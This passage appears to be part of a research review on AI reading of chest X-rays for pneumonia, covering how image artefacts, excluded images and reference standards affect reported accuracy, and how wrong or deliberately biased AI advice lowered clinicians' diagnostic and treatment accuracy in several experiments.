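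Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues have since measured how portable films affect two products. When CT showed no airspace disease, one tool raised a false alarm on 5.2% of standard back-to-front films and 17.9% of portable ones. The other tool's rate rose from 5.6% to 13.9%. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, one tool's sensitivity fell from 72% on standard films to 45% on portable ones, while the other's barely changed (86% and 83%). A hospital therefore cannot assume that one product's results on portable films apply to another.

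Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to portable films' lower technical quality, magnification and awkward positioning. That is plausible, but patients who need a portable film are sicker and more likely to have several abnormalities. The Danish tools also did worse on films with several abnormalities. Neither study compared portable and standard films of equally ill patients, so it is not clear how many of the extra false alarms come from the equipment.

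### Images that the tests leave out

Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (*Navigating the Spectrum*, 2024) tested the AI product InferRead DR Chest under nearly ideal conditions in Greifswald, Germany. They started with 2,267 patients and excluded 761, for reasons that included X-rays taken with the patient lying down, incomplete findings and poor image quality. The remaining 1,506 had all stood for their X-rays, which were all taken on one model of Philips machine.

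The software flagged pneumonia in 422 patients (28.0%), compared with 179 (11.9%) for the radiologists. The radiologists rejected 256 of the software's findings and diagnosed 13 cases that it had missed. The false alarms included dense breast tissue in younger women, congested blood vessels and poorly defined lung masses. The software tended to miss early infiltrates and those behind the heart.

This result shows that a product can raise many apparent false alarms on good films from a single machine, so fixing every scanner artefact would not remove them. The comparison is not entirely fair to the software, because the radiologists also had a side view of the chest, which it did not use. Two specialists settled disagreements between the radiologists and the software, knowing the software's findings and without requiring a CT scan to confirm their decision.

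Other tests have also excluded poor images. Basar and colleagues left out 68 patients whose X-ray or CT was incomplete or technically inadequate. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues left out films that were spoiled by movement or did not show the whole chest. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a Brazilian test of the product ChestEye, also excluded inadequate images. This is reasonable because radiologists cannot establish the right answer for a film they cannot read. But an archive that forwards films automatically may send the software the kinds of images that the tests excluded.

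Some evidence suggests that visible objects cause less trouble than one might expect. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, a review of lung-cancer cases, includes films on which heart-monitor leads, wires in the breastbone and nipple markers did not mislead the software. Ho and colleagues deliberately included 56 films with skin folds in their pneumothorax study and found no significant effect on readers' accuracy. But the review presents selected cases, and neither source concerns pneumonia or scanner faults.

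### What counts as the right answer

The same software can look excellent or mediocre depending on the reference standard. Suppose radiologists reading X-rays are right about 71 of 100 patients, and a model gives the same answer as the radiologists for 98 of them. The model is 98% accurate when measured against the radiologists' reports, but only 69% to 73% accurate when measured against the patients' true condition, because it repeats nearly all of the radiologists' mistakes.

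Something like this probably explains much of the drop in performance that Hofmeister and colleagues found when they compared their pneumonia model with an expert panel instead of radiologists' reports. Even radiologists reading CT scans agreed with the panel in 79.0% of the Swiss patients and 89.6% of the French ones. The model, reading X-rays, agreed with the panel in 71.0% and 72.6%, respectively.

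The model's overall accuracy was close to that of senior radiologists, but in Switzerland it made more false diagnoses of pneumonia, offset by fewer missed cases. It wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in 24 of the 67 Swiss patients who did not have it, while the two radiologists did so in 9 and 15. In France the difference was small, with 24 false diagnoses by the model and 22 by the radiologist among 90 patients without pneumonia. A single accuracy figure would hide the Swiss difference, which matters to a clinician deciding how far to trust a positive result.

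The hospitals and patients had changed too, so Kim and colleagues, whose results Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues describe, offer a cleaner comparison because they scored one algorithm against three reference standards. Its AUROC was 0.77 when every abnormality on CT counted, 0.84 when only those visible on the X-ray counted, and 0.87 when only the clearly visible ones did. Sensitivity rose from 69.6% by the CT standard to 82.7% by the X-ray-visible standard.

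The newer studies fall between these extremes. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues left out 697 of 1,854 CT-confirmed airspace abnormalities because radiologists could not see them on the X-ray. Counting all 697 as misses would have lowered one tool's sensitivity from 63% to 39%. But most of the 697 were thin strips of collapsed lung, which few doctors would expect a chest X-ray to show.

A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers decided who was ill. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a Brazilian trial, reports an AUROC of 0.92 for consolidation in an external test on 1,092 X-rays, with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Thoracic radiologists had read 586 of the X-rays twice. The sensitivity is higher than hChestXR's 77%, but the specificity is lower than its 82%. The reference standards also differ, and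 a model tested against readings of X-rays has an easier task than one tested against CT.

### Comparing hospitals and altering images

All the product tests above, and most studies of research models, compare groups of films that differ in several ways at once. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. Pneumonia was one of the six labels. Performance fell substantially on the outside collections. Portable films were not the cause, because the researchers used only back-to-front films, but differences in patients, machines, image processing and labelling could explain the fall. Two radiologists who checked a sample often disagreed with the labels.

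Editing an image isolates the effect of an artefact, because the patient and the correct diagnosis stay the same and only the edit can explain a change in the model's output. Santomartino and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a clear example in 2024 with X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to estimate how mature the skeleton is. The model they tested had won a 2017 competition at this task.

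A bone age prediction model did well on more than 1,400 images from a competition and more than 1,200 from an outside collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. AuntMinnie's *bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world* describes how researchers then rotated and flipped the images, swapped black and white, added a side marker, and changed the brightness, contrast and resolution. After these changes, the model made clinically significant errors on 57% of the Digital Hand Atlas images, according to Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests*. Many of these errors would have changed the diagnosis.

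A chest X-ray model may likewise pass a test on outside images and still fail when only the image processing changes. Such changes are realistic, as some of Mount Sinai's stored images had black and white reversed. The hand model is a convolutional network (RSNA model card, 2024), as are many chest models.

The 57% figure from the bone-age test can't be used to estimate how often a chest model would make an error. Estimating bone age means judging the shape of bones, which have sharp edges, whereas pneumonia may appear as a faint grey patch. A chest model could therefore be more sensitive to changes in contrast and less sensitive to small rotations. The test also didn't include grid lines, ghost images or a badly calibrated detector, so a chest model would need its own test with those faults.

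### General-purpose models

Some people now show X-rays to general-purpose AI models. University of Washington's *AI fails to reliably detect pediatric pneumonia on X-ray* describes a September 2025 study that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and an unspecified version of ChatGPT. The models had to sort children's chest X-rays into bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and normal. On average, they were right 31% of the time, about the same as random guessing. On normal X-rays, they were right only 18% of the time. When a model was given the same image twice, it gave the same answer in only 46% to 71% of cases.

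The researchers did not alter the images, so their study shows poor performance without linking it to artefacts. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) took 100 normal chest X-rays and 100 showing COVID-19 or pneumonia, and made copies with added noise, motion blur, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. The mild versions were still readable. They tested GPT-4o, the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, and two models trained on medical material, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma.

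Average accuracy on the unaltered X-rays was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Mild artefacts cut accuracy by about a tenth of its original value. Of the five artefact types, noise is the most like an under-exposed film, and it reduced accuracy the most. With noise, the accuracy of BiomedCLIP, the best model on the unaltered X-rays, fell from 76% to 47%, no better than guessing. The Claude models flagged more of the diseased X-rays after the researchers added artefacts, yet their overall accuracy fell. Cheng and colleagues think these models probably mistook artefacts for disease. This is the most direct evidence here that image faults can cause false alarms on chest X-rays, although the faults were simulated and the models were not products that hospitals buy for reading X-rays.

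Performance also depended on the instructions. On X-rays with motion blur, GPT-4o found 81% of the diseased cases when it had to answer in a fixed format, but only 33% when asked to reason step by step. A single test with one set of instructions may therefore not reliably predict how the same model would behave in another hospital's software.

Tests on several kinds of medical image show that models differ widely in how much performance they lose when images are corrupted. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, found severe losses in five medical models. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of questions about clean images correctly and lost 36.1 percentage points on corrupted ones, while GPT-4o-mini and the medical models lost fewer than 8. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can also show a small loss,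 because it has little accuracy to lose. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, for example, MedGemma called most images normal. Developers have released newer general-purpose models since these tests, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the models would flag copies of the images that were too distorted for anyone to diagnose reliably. On chest X-rays, the models did so only 11.5% of the time. The flagging rate also depended on the answer format. With very noisy brain scans, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the poor quality 63% of the time in free-form answers, but only 5% of the time when it had to fill in a fixed form. A clinician who receives only "normal" or "diseased" from such a model would usually get no warning that the image was unreadable.

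## What happened to clinicians when a model relied on the wrong feature?

In the best-known trial of this question, hospital clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a model that relied on an irrelevant feature. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues published the trial in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 as *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. They planted three errors. The closest to a scanner artefact depended on an image-processing filter, but it produced false predictions of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. The false predictions of pneumonia depended on the patient's age.

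The researchers had some reason to expect a better result. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), the same Michigan group reported that its model focused on pacemakers when it looked for heart failure. The group suggested that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and discount the output, since they also know the patient's complaints and physical examination findings. The US Food and Drug Administration has similarly asked developers to make their software's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The trial tested whether clinicians would catch a model's error, with and without a saliency map.

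### Nine patients, three questions about each

The online survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and included 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. All treated patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their median age as 34. About a third had used decision-support software before, and two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

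Each clinician worked through nine vignettes (written patient cases) that gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest radiograph. Pneumonia, heart failure and COPD can each cause acute respiratory failure, and a patient may have more than one of them. The clinician therefore judged each condition separately, then chose any combination of antibiotics, steroids and intravenous diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid), or no treatment.

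| Cases | Advice | Diagnostic judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First two | None | 6 |
| Middle six: three of them | Standard model | 9 |
| Middle six: the other three | Biased model | 9, of which 3 had a biased score |
| Last one | A hypothetical colleague | 3 |

The model gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. According to the trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of six arms. Each arm combined one of the three planted errors with either scores alone or scores plus a saliency map. There were 231 clinicians who saw scores alone and 226 who also saw maps. The maps appeared only when a score was above 50. Nobody told the clinicians whether a case came with the standard model or the biased one.

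### The three planted errors

The first biased model always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. The second always gave a high heart-failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always gave a high COPD score when a particular filter had been applied to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

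A network could learn to detect any of these features. In their 2020 paper on shortcuts, Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to identify patient characteristics from a single chest X-ray. The AUROC for a body mass index of 30 or more was 0.91 among the Michigan patients. The AUROC for an age of 63 or over was 0.72 among those patients and 0.95 in the much larger CheXpert collection. The team also trained networks to identify which of two smoothing filters had been applied to an image, and the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 depending on how different the filters were.

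The planted errors were probably cruder than most real-world shortcuts. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained one model to predict age and then presented its output to clinicians as a pneumonia score. Its saliency maps highlighted features such as bone density, which tends to fall with age, instead of the lungs. A model that also used real signs of disease would be right more often, and its maps might look more sensible.

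The three errors also differed in how believable they were. Pneumonia is more common in old age, so a high score for an 85-year-old looks reasonable. A processing filter has no medical connection with COPD, but a clinician who sees only the score cannot tell that the filter caused it. Only three of the nine cases were biased, so participants also had little chance to work out the model's rule from its mistakes.

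### Accuracy with good and bad advice

| Advice | Scores alone | Scores and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

Without advice, clinicians made 27 wrong judgements in every 100. The standard model's scores reduced that to about 24, and the biased model's scores raised it to about 38. Saliency maps prevented only about 2 of the 11 extra errors associated with the biased model, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that this improvement was not statistically significant.

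The standard and biased cases both came in the middle of the survey, after the two baseline cases. Tiredness or practice could have changed accuracy between the baseline and later cases, but neither would easily explain why accuracy rose with one model and fell with the other.

The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that the loss of accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning more false diagnoses. That fits the researchers' design, in which each error could only raise a score. The result is therefore useful for understanding artefacts that imitate disease, but much less useful for understanding those that lower the score and hide an infection.

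Clinicians did not always follow the model. The University of Michigan article includes the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia to whom the age-based model gave a high pneumonia score. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though the map highlighted areas outside the lungs, but others evidently did not.

### What 11.3 points means for the affected judgement

Clinicians made three judgements on each case with the biased model, and the misleading score concerned only one of them. The size of the effect depends on whether the 61.7% covers all three judgements or only the affected one. The registration defines accuracy over three judgements per case, but does not specify whether this applies to the biased model.

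Clinicians make 300 judgements for every 100 patients. If the figure covers all three judgements per patient, they would get 219 right at baseline and 185 right with the biased model, 34 fewer. If accuracy on the two unaffected judgements stayed at 73%, accuracy on the affected one would have dropped to 39%. If accuracy on those two instead rose to 75.9%, as it did with the standard model, accuracy on the affected one would have dropped to 33%. In either case, most clinicians who received a misleading score would have reached the wrong answer.

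If the figure covers only the affected judgement, clinicians made 11 more mistakes per 100 patients on that judgement but were still right more than half the time.

The second reading is more likely, judging by the design of the same group's next experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), the team used only the affected judgements to calculate accuracy under wrong advice, and recruited enough clinicians to detect a 10% fall in diagnostic accuracy. That target would be oddly small if the earlier trial had found a fall of 34 points or more on the affected judgement, but it makes sense if the earlier fall was 11.3 points. This evidence is circumstantial, because researchers sometimes plan for a smaller effect than they expect.

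Even the smaller figure may understate how much a wrong score lowers accuracy. The age-based model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high pneumonia score. Some people of that age with respiratory failure do have pneumonia, so the score was right for them even though it was based on age. If one in three of the affected patients had the predicted disease, and clinicians judged those patients as accurately as at baseline, accuracy for the rest would have fallen by about 17 points instead of 11.3.

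### From diagnosis to treatment

A false diagnosis of pneumonia matters mostly because it affects what the doctor does next. The trial's registration lists treatment choices as a secondary outcome, along with accuracy for each of the three diagnoses. News coverage focused on accuracy across all three diagnoses combined, which cannot show whether clinicians were easier to mislead about pneumonia than about heart failure or COPD. The coverage also left out how much the hypothetical colleague's advice changed clinicians' answers in the last case.

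The 2025 study measured treatment directly and used a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Jabbour and colleagues prepared 45 vignettes from real patients admitted to a large academic hospital with acute respiratory failure in 2017. At least four physicians had independently reviewed each patient's record and rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were each to be a cause. The average of their ratings served as the reference standard. A treatment decision counted as correct if it matched that standard: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

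The model made three predictions per patient, 135 in all. The researchers picked out 28 on which it was nearly always wrong, of which 14 concerned pneumonia, eight heart failure and six COPD. They then compared the treatment decisions that 259 clinicians in nine states made in these cases with and without the model's advice. Clinicians working alone made the right decision 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 47–75%), compared with 50% (36–65%) for those who saw the wrong predictions.

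The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), even though the two intervals overlap widely. Each percentage is uncertain because some patients are much harder to treat correctly than others. The comparison was more precise than either percentage because clinicians faced the same set of questions with and without advice, and the statistical model allowed for differences between patients.

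Clinicians made both kinds of treatment error more often when they saw the wrong advice than when they worked alone. They gave treatment in 55% of the decisions where the patient did not need it, up from 40%, and left it out in 41% of the decisions where the patient did, up from 31%. For pneumonia, these errors mean giving antibiotics to someone without the infection or leaving an infection untreated. The published rates combine all three conditions, so they do not show how often either error happened with pneumonia.

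The percentages also come from patients who were difficult for the model to diagnose, so they don't represent error rates in hospital care generally. The team had chosen diagnostic accuracy as its main outcome in advance, but the paper reports treatment accuracy in its main text and diagnostic accuracy in an appendix. According to the paper, both showed the same trend.

For another group of clinicians in the study, the software hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message leaving the decision to them. Their treatment accuracy was 55%, between the other two figures. They gave unnecessary treatment at the usual rate, but left out necessary treatment as often as the clinicians who had seen the wrong predictions.

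### What this means for scanner artefacts and pneumonia

One of the three errors planted in the 2023 trial was an image-processing mark, but the error planted for pneumonia was a different one. The 2025 study included 14 wrong pneumonia predictions but did not investigate why the model made them. Neither study therefore shows how clinicians respond when an artefact causes a false pneumonia score.

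It is still reasonable to infer that clinicians would be misled in that situation. A clinician who receives only a score sees the same number whether it came from bone density, a processing filter or a badly calibrated detector. The cause can matter only indirectly, by affecting which patients get the wrong score and what else the clinician knows about them. A model that overcalls pneumonia in 80-year-olds makes its errors on patients in whom pneumonia is already plausible. A faulty detector would affect everyone examined on that machine, including young patients with no fever or cough, whose doctors would have more reason to doubt the score.

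Unlike age, an image fault that misleads the model may also alter the film that the clinician checks. Grain or heavy sharpening could make the clinician more cautious about the AI's score, or could make the lungs look abnormal to both the clinician and the model. The trial's registration does not describe how visible the filter was, so it is unclear which of these effects was more likely in the COPD arms.

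The results for COPD may not carry over to pneumonia either. Doctors diagnose COPD largely from the patient's symptoms, smoking history and earlier breathing tests, and the X-ray plays a smaller part than it does in pneumonia. Clinicians may therefore have less independent evidence to help them reject a false pneumonia score than a false COPD score.

Separate results for the filter would also be imprecise. If the researchers divided the 231 clinicians without saliency maps evenly, about 77 saw the filter-based error in three cases each, giving 231 affected judgements. A percentage based on that number has a margin of error of at least 6 points in either direction, and the margin is wider still because each clinician answered several times and many saw the same patients.

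### How news reports blurred the result

AuntMinnieEurope's headline attributes the loss of accuracy to "AI imaging bias", but two of the three planted errors depended on the patient's age or weight, not on how the image was taken or processed. The Hospitalist doesn't name any of the three features. The University of Michigan article gives the age-based pneumonia error as its only example of a biased model and doesn't mention the filter. Someone who read that article alongside AuntMinnieEurope's headline could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the researchers tested false pneumonia diagnoses caused by imaging faults.

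Some news reports also changed the numbers. AuntMinnieEurope gives 572 participants, whereas the registration and the University of Michigan article both give 457. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy "decreased by 11.3%", but it fell by 11.3 percentage points, from 73.0% to 61.7%. A relative decrease of 11.3% would have left it at 64.8%. The same article opens with the statement that the biased models "did not improve" clinicians' accuracy, when they substantially reduced it.

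### Would the same happen on a ward?

Participants may have checked the model's advice less carefully than they would for a real patient, because a wrong answer in an online survey harms nobody. In their 2025 paper, Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that the greater pressure to be right on a ward might change how much clinicians rely on AI. They argue that a survey is still a sensible first step because trials during patient care carry their own risks.

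*Automation Bias and Assistive AI* (Khera, Simon and Ross, 2023), an editorial that accompanied the 2023 trial, called the results concerning and warned that lack of time would probably add to errors from automation bias. Survey participants did not have to run a ward while they answered, but they still worked quickly. In the 2025 survey, which allowed people to stop and come back later, the median clinician finished nine cases in about 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per patient.

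Khera and colleagues also pointed out that deferring to a model can help patients when the model is accurate and harm them when it is not. In the trial, without saliency maps, good advice raised accuracy by 2.9 points and biased advice lowered it by 11.3, so as a rough estimate, it takes about four judgements with good advice to make up for one with biased advice. If the 11.3-point drop applies only to the judgement made with biased advice, a hospital would lose accuracy overall once such advice affected more than about a fifth of judgements. This estimate assumes that clinicians keep trusting the software as much, which they might not do after a run of obvious mistakes. It also treats all errors as equally serious.

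In the trial, half of the cases with AI advice contained a planted error, which is probably far more than a clinician would see in routine use. It is unclear which way this affects the result. Frequent errors may have made participants suspicious of the model, whereas clinicians who have used a reliable product for months may check it less, and would then be more likely to be misled when a new detector or a software update causes it to make errors.

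A stronger objection is that the errors were artificial, and the researchers have a partial answer. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps for the biased models were meant to be obvious, showing that the model relied entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the condition. The team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the scores. If clinicians overlook an error that obvious, they are unlikely to do better with a subtle one. But a model with a subtle shortcut would give fewer wrong scores, so the total harm could be smaller even if each error were harder to spot.

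The participants were younger than the average clinician, and they decide on treatment rather than specialize in reading images. The researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might understand the saliency maps better. Training may also matter. In the 2025 study, wrong advice cut treatment accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians, although the study was too small to compare the two groups formally. Radiologists might be harder to mislead about an infiltrate, but many doctors who first act on a chest X-ray are not radiologists.

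The choice of patients could also have affected the comparison. People aged 80 or over often have several illnesses at once, and may be harder to diagnose even without a model's advice. If the cases with biased scores were harder than the baseline cases, some of the fall in accuracy would be due to the patients rather than the advice. This is less of a concern for the 2025 study, which compared answers to the same questions with and without AI and still found that treatment accuracy fell by 12 points.

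The two studies also differ in when they were registered. The University of Michigan registration for the 2023 trial first appeared in October 2023, more than eight months after the survey closed, so it cannot show which outcomes the team had chosen before seeing the data. The 2025 team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any responses.

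## Do other experiments with wrong AI advice find the same?

Other experiments mostly find the same. When researchers recorded answers separately for right and wrong advice, clinicians usually did much worse with wrong advice, as in the 2023 *JAMA* trial. The two exceptions are a small experiment in which wrong advice made no measurable difference, and a study of 140 radiologists in which larger AI errors harmed readings overall but the trend was reversed for pneumonia. None of the experiments compared here gave clinicians a false pneumonia result caused by a scanner artefact.

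### Skin folds that look like a collapsed lung

The pneumothorax study by Ho and colleagues comes closest to testing artefacts. It included many films on which a skin fold looked like the edge of a collapsed lung, because doctors at the team's hospital in Taiwan often asked for help with such films. Skin folds imitate disease, though they are not scanner artefacts. The readers used a commercial AI product, Lunit Insight CXR.

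With the software's help, the nine junior readers raised fewer false alarms on films with skin folds. The paper reports a drop from 5% to 2%, but these are shares of all the junior readers' readings, including films on which a false alarm was impossible. Of the 56 films with skin folds, 38 showed no pneumothorax, so the nine readers had 342 chances to raise a false alarm. The percentages imply that they raised about 56 without the software (16%) and 22 with it (7%). With the software, they also missed fewer of the pneumothoraces on skin-fold films, about a third instead of about half. The nine senior readers raised false alarms on roughly 3% of the skin-fold films with or without the software. One passage in the paper gives the number of films with skin folds as only 41, but the percentages fit 56.

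In this study, skin folds misled people and the software helped correct their mistakes. But some junior radiographers still mistook a 77-year-old man's skin fold for a pneumothorax after looking at the software's output.

Portable films lowered overall accuracy (p = 0.002), but skin folds did not significantly affect it. The software helped about as much on films with skin folds as on films without (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues did not report separately on the films the software got wrong. Given its high AUROC, it was probably right about most of the films. They also cite a test by Hillis and colleagues in which skin folds lowered an AI model's AUROC only from 0.982 to 0.964. Skin folds are common enough for developers to train on, but a new detector fault may not be.

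### False pneumonia advice

A 2024 study led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood at Johns Hopkins University did give physicians false pneumonia advice. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a short patient history and advice from a simulated AI assistant. The researchers told them the assistant performed about as well as experts. Each physician received correct advice in six randomly chosen cases and incorrect advice in the other two.

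Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area (a local explanation), while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison (a global explanation). When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In four of the eight cases, the wrong advice was a diagnosis of pneumonia. One of these patients had a normal chest, one had pulmonary oedema and two had a pneumothorax. Physicians who received the right advice on these four X-rays reached the correct diagnosis in 597 of 636 readings (94%), compared with 53 of 225 (24%) for those who received the wrong advice. The advice was assigned at random, so the difficulty of the X-rays cannot explain the gap.

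The experiment does not show how much of that gap came from false advice making physicians less accurate. Physicians looked at each X-ray before they saw the advice, but they did not record a diagnosis then. If they would have been right 80% of the time on their own, for example, the false advice lowered their accuracy by 56 percentage points and the right advice raised it by 14.

The eight cases and the advice came from an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which tested them on 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the study presented it as coming from an AI system and half as coming from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Each physician again received wrong advice on two cases.

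Among the radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times and 28% accepted it both times. The rest rejected it once, so radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice overall. The same calculation gives about 38% for the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. If these are percentage points, which fits the individual scores, accuracy with right advice was about 90% for radiologists and 75% for the other physicians.

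Physicians in the Johns Hopkins study seem to have coped worse with wrong advice, but the two teams scored answers differently. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as correct, even if the physician's own diagnosis was wrong, whereas the Johns Hopkins team required the correct diagnosis. The studies also do not confirm each other independently, because if the eight pieces of wrong advice were unusually persuasive, they would have affected both.

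The wrong advice was probably persuasive, because radiologists had checked that it was plausible and it came with written findings to support it. A faulty detector's errors would not be chosen for plausibility, so some of its false alarms might be easier to reject.

### Comparing wrong advice with no advice

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

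The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw a result of "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from real software but actually chosen by a researcher. The result was a false alarm on eight films and a missed cancer on four. The team excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting the cover story.

On the eight false-alarm films, the remaining five radiologists wrongly asked for a CT scan 51% of the time without AI and 81% to 86% of the time with it. On the other four films, they missed 3% of the cancers without AI and 21% to 33% with it. The ranges cover three ways of presenting the AI's result. Five radiologists reading eight films make only 40 judgements per session, so the percentages are imprecise. The 51% has a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 82%. Still, five of the six comparisons with the first session, which was without AI, were statistically significant,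 and the sixth was just short of significance (p = 0.052).

The session without AI always came first, so the radiologists' habits could have changed between sessions. But a general decline would not explain the result, because the same radiologists became more accurate on the films with correct advice.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, also included readings without AI but found no harm from wrong advice. Their 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays from the NIH collection. The X-rays showed a lung mass or nodule, an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax or a pleural effusion, and pneumonia was never the correct answer. The advice came from a real model, and the researchers chose X-rays so that the model was wrong on a third of them.

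Each physician read three films without advice and three with the model's diagnosis alone. Another three came with the diagnosis and a saliency map. The remaining three came with the diagnosis and four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of the suggested condition. This last method, which the team calls 2-factor retrieval, is meant to encourage physicians to check the diagnosis by comparing the patient's film with known examples.

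When the model read a film correctly, physicians were correct 45% of the time without advice, 64% with the diagnosis alone, 65% with the map and 69% with the retrieved examples. When it read a film incorrectly, the corresponding figures were 24%, 27%, 25% and 27%.

Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the model was wrong. That is possible, but these films were so difficult that accuracy could not have fallen much. Each percentage for the wrong advice is also based on only about 69 readings, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the study could have missed moderate harm. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that physicians ignored the advice, because some who would have made a different mistake alone may have adopted the model's mistake instead.

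The results also show that a comparison without a baseline can be misleading. When physicians saw only the model's diagnosis, their accuracy was 37 points higher on the films the model got right than on those it got wrong. But the gap was already 21 points when physicians had no advice, because the films that were hard for the model were hard for them too.

The retrieved examples had an advantage of only five points over the diagnosis alone, which could be due to chance. They also gave no visible protection when the model was wrong. A physician comparing a film covered in grid lines with four clear cases of pneumonia might notice the difference, but this experiment did not test that.

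### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had enough readings to study how the size and direction of an AI error matter. They analysed 140 radiologists' readings of X-rays from 324 patients, made with and without help from a real AI model. The model gave a probability for each of 15 findings, and the radiologists then gave their own probabilities from 0 to 100. The researchers measured error as the distance from a reference probability. If a radiologist said 70 and the reference was 40, the error was 30 points.

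When the AI was within 20 points of the reference, its advice reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. Their error grew by 1.5 points when the AI was 20 to 40 points off, and by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. The last figure is uncertain because the AI was that far off in only 371 readings.

The direction of the AI's error mattered as well. The radiologists' error grew by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, and shrank by 2.7 points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. Their readings were slightly better even when the AI's probability was 40 to 60 points too low. Yu and colleagues warn against using these results to infer how radiologists use the advice, because the AI's probability is related to both the patient's true condition and what the radiologist would have said anyway.

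Contrary to the overall pattern, radiologists assessing bacterial or lobar pneumonia and consolidation benefited more when the AI's error was larger. For consolidation, underestimates led to better readings than overestimates, so the reversal might arise if most of the large errors were underestimates. That explanation is less certain for pneumonia, where the direction of the error made no significant difference. Findings on other chest conditions may therefore not apply to pneumonia.

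Other experiments do not show that misses by AI are generally less harmful than false alarms. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms raised the error rate by 29 to 35 percentage points and wrong "normal" results raised it by 18 to 30, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong advice increased both unnecessary and missed treatment.

The Johns Hopkins results depended on the case. When the advice was congested blood vessels for a patient who had pneumonia, physicians got 24 of 45 readings right, a higher rate than when the advice falsely reported pneumonia. But when the advice was "normal" for a patient with a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), they got only 10 of 48 right. Gaube and colleagues had already found that wrong advice had large effects in the hernia case and in a case of pneumothorax at the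 top of the lung. Readers often overlook abnormalities at the top of the lung and behind the heart.

The table compares the experiments. Percentages are accuracy unless the cell gives another measure. The figures for Gaube and colleagues' experiment are estimates from their published results.

| Study | Readers | Images | AI | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
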